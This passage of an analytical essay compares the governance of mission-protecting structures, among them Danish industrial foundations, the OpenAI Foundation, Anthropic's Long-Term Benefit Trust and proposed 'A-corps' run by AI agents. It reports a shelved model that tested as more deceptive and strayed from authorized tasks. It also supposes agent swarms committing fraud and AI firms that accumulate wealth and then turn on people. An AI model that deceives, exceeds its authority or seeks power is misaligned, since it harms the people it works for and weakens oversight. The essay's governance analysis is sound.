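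Evidence from Denmark mostly contradicts Hart and Zingales's worry that a board nobody can remove would tolerate bad managers. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer. About 60% of them lasted 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Some of that gap must come from selection, since founders rarely set up a foundation to own a company that is about to fail. Earlier studies had also found such companies about as profitable as others, which is harder to attribute to selection.

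Henry Hansmann and Thomsen looked for the reason by studying data on 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. The companies did better when there was more "managerial distance" between them and their foundations, for instance when different people sat on the two boards. Foundation directors who don't run the business seem to judge it more objectively.

All this shows that a foundation can keep a company alive and well run, but not that it can keep the company humane. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out the company's chairman and six other directors because it thought they had responded too slowly to competition in weight-loss drugs. The foundation evidently had power over the board, but used it to try to win back customers. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, belongs almost entirely to a charitable foundation that has spent its dividends on hospitals and schools, although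 a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. Bosch still supplied engine-control equipment for diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests and polluted the air, and in 2019 it paid a fine of €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly.

### Votes on conduct

Hart and Zingales would rather let shareholders vote on how their company behaves, since people who would sell their shares to a polluter may still vote against pollution. In 2021, for example, Engine No. 1, an investment fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the company's board. The fund argued that ExxonMobil was unprepared for a move away from fossil fuels, though it presented this mainly as a danger to profits.

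Shareholders can vote only on what they know about. DuPont's shareholders could not have voted to stop using C8 in 1984, because the company kept the contamination secret. Many companies also give their founders extra votes, and founders with 50.1% of the votes can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Shareholders are also richer than average, and few of them live downstream of the company's pollution, so they don't represent everyone the company affects.

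### Liability for harm

Making a company pay for the damage it does is the natural remedy for indifference. This can fail when the company expects not to get caught, as the DuPont case suggests, or when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance this year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it's worth, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It would turn down a $50 million precaution that would prevent the disaster. A law that made the company insure against the full $100 billion would change this, because an insurer would charge far more to cover the risk than the precaution costs. But the insurer would have to understand the risk and be able to pay the claim.

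For autonomous AI, List wanted somebody to accept liability in advance if the system was not fit to bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that this may be unjust. An AI system might diagnose illness better than doctors do but occasionally make a mistake nobody could have foreseen. Everyone benefits from the system, so it seems unfair to make one person pay for all its mistakes just so that someone is responsible. The reply suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate victims without blaming anyone.

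Such a scheme could weaken the incentive to be careful. If ten hospitals paid equal shares into a fund, a hospital whose AI did $10 million of harm would pay only $1 million of the cost. The fund could correct this by charging more to hospitals with worse records, though that would bring back some of the liability the scheme was meant to avoid.

### OpenAI's changing structure

Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to build AI for the benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation, but OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to write their missions into their legal structures. They are the most important current test of whether that can work.

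OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in December 2015 so that it would not need to earn a financial return. It soon needed more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the charity.

On November 17, 2023, the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no seats on the board and no legal way to stop the dismissal. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As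 Anthropic Goes Public*).

An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns, although people often describe the crisis as profit defeating safety. The crisis does show that controlling a legal entity gives a board little power when the staff can take the business elsewhere. AI agents couldn't threaten to do this, so the board of an automated company might be much harder to defy, which would be good only if the board had good aims.

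In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control over the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on investors' profits. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California, the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

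Those are strong powers, but the people who hold them have divided loyalties. The foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a report by critics. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the California agreement. The foundation's board would need six votes to act against the company, and at least four of them would have to come from people who also direct the company. Hansmann and Thomsen's research suggests this is the wrong way to set up a foundation.

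The foundation's wealth creates another conflict. It has $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If nearly all of that money is in OpenAI shares, a decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $17 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. Even directors who didn't care about getting rich would have a humane reason to hesitate before halting a profitable model. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker, "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

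The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling its shares. According to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, it also holds a special share that would let it keep control of the board after the sale. It would then exercise control through a share that carries no financial stake, which is how Anthropic's trust already works.

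### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, but its founders thought that status too weak. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors balance profit against the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public. So the company created a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in it. The trust holds a single share, which pays nothing, can't be sold, and is used only to elect directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise over time, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes.

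Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, states that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Another special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

The trust's majority depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and that the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. In a dispute with the founders, the trust could replace its three directors but would still need the seventh to win a vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can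 overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian of the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Its stake in the company's profits | 26% | None |
| Directors it can replace by itself | All | 3 of 7 |
| Explicit power to halt a model | Yes, through its safety committee | None in the prospectus, as far as one legal scholar could see |
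| Main threat to its independence | 9 of 11 directors also run the company | The founders' votes and their part in choosing the first trustees |

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Gadinis thinks the trust can't dictate everyday decisions, so trustees who disagreed with management would have to go through the effort of replacing directors.

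The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Frazier calls this reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Outsiders can't check all the rules the trustees work under because the trust agreement isn't public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

A board that doesn't control the business may be unable to protect a company's mission, even when its powers are in writing. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories. The independent board objected but could not enforce the decision to stop.

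### The record in 2026

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized.

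This is the kind of evidence to look for, because the company gave up revenue during a race with its rivals. But customers don't want a deceptive assistant either, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. The sacrifice was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Jain cited the company's own standards, so the decision is better evidence that its managers showed restraint than that the foundation can restrain them.

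Both companies have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other groups. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Six outsiders reading DuPont's memos would have made its secret much harder to keep. But evaluators can only report what they find, so someone else has to act on it.

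On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

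Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals or used leaks as an excuse. But the dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI is right. The three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and in Milgram's experiments people were far more likely to disobey when they saw others disobey. Outside evaluators are also less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them.

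Neither guardian is known to have publicly overruled management since 2023, so the record so far is better evidence about the people in charge than about the legal structures. Competition may also limit what any guardian can do. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Its position is like that of a considerate manager at one of the five factories on the river, who would welcome a rule that bound the other four.

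### Companies run by AI agents

Benefit corporations and trusts assume that people run the company. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, for businesses that AI agents run. The proposal addresses the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for what the agents do. If a swarm of agents commits a fraud and then shuts down, a court may be unable to tell which agent was responsible or who sent it. Punishing the owner won't always help either, because an owner can't foresee or supervise everything the agents do.

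An A-corp could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would be identifiable people listed in a public register. When it was set up, an AI manager would receive a digital key that authorized it to act for the company. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Courts would treat anything done with these permissions as an act of the A-corp, and records would show which permission an agent had used. The law would require AI agents to register before doing significant business and would punish companies that dealt with unregistered ones.

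The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though a court could pursue them personally if they had ordered a fraud or left the A-corp with too little money. The A-corp would pay for harm out of its own property. Whatever its agents want, they need money and computing power to get it, so the threat of losing these should make them careful even if they don't care about the law. They would also have reason to share the key only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose the wrong agents would waste their resources and fail, so the survivors should behave like single agents with consistent aims, much as List's group agents do.

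The threat works only on an A-corp with enough to lose. Suppose one could make $500,000 by fraud, with a 20% chance that a court would find out and take everything it owned. If it owned $2 million, its expected loss would be $400,000, which is less than it would make from the fraud. If it owned $5 million, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the fraud would no longer be worth the risk. Punishment therefore works better on richer A-corps, but they could also do the most damage if they stopped obeying.

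The main reason to worry about giving autonomous firms legal standing is that, once they could own property and defend it in court, they might accumulate wealth while behaving well and turn on people when they became strong enough. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful to criminals and could move to whichever country regulated them least. *How to Count AIs* argues that agents would seek resources anyway, and that the state can tax or confiscate wealth held openly. A country could also refuse unregistered agents access to its markets and computers. Law-abiding A-corps would also have reason to stop a rogue one, because they would depend on trade and a stable legal order.

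That is a good argument for keeping track of AI agents, but a register and liability for their owners could do much of that without letting the agents control property. The proposal gives agents control of property because it relies on their having something to lose. But it also lets the owners undo that incentive by paying the A-corp's assets out to themselves and closing it. *How to Count AIs* therefore suggests that owners might instead pay the agents a kind of salary, by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals.
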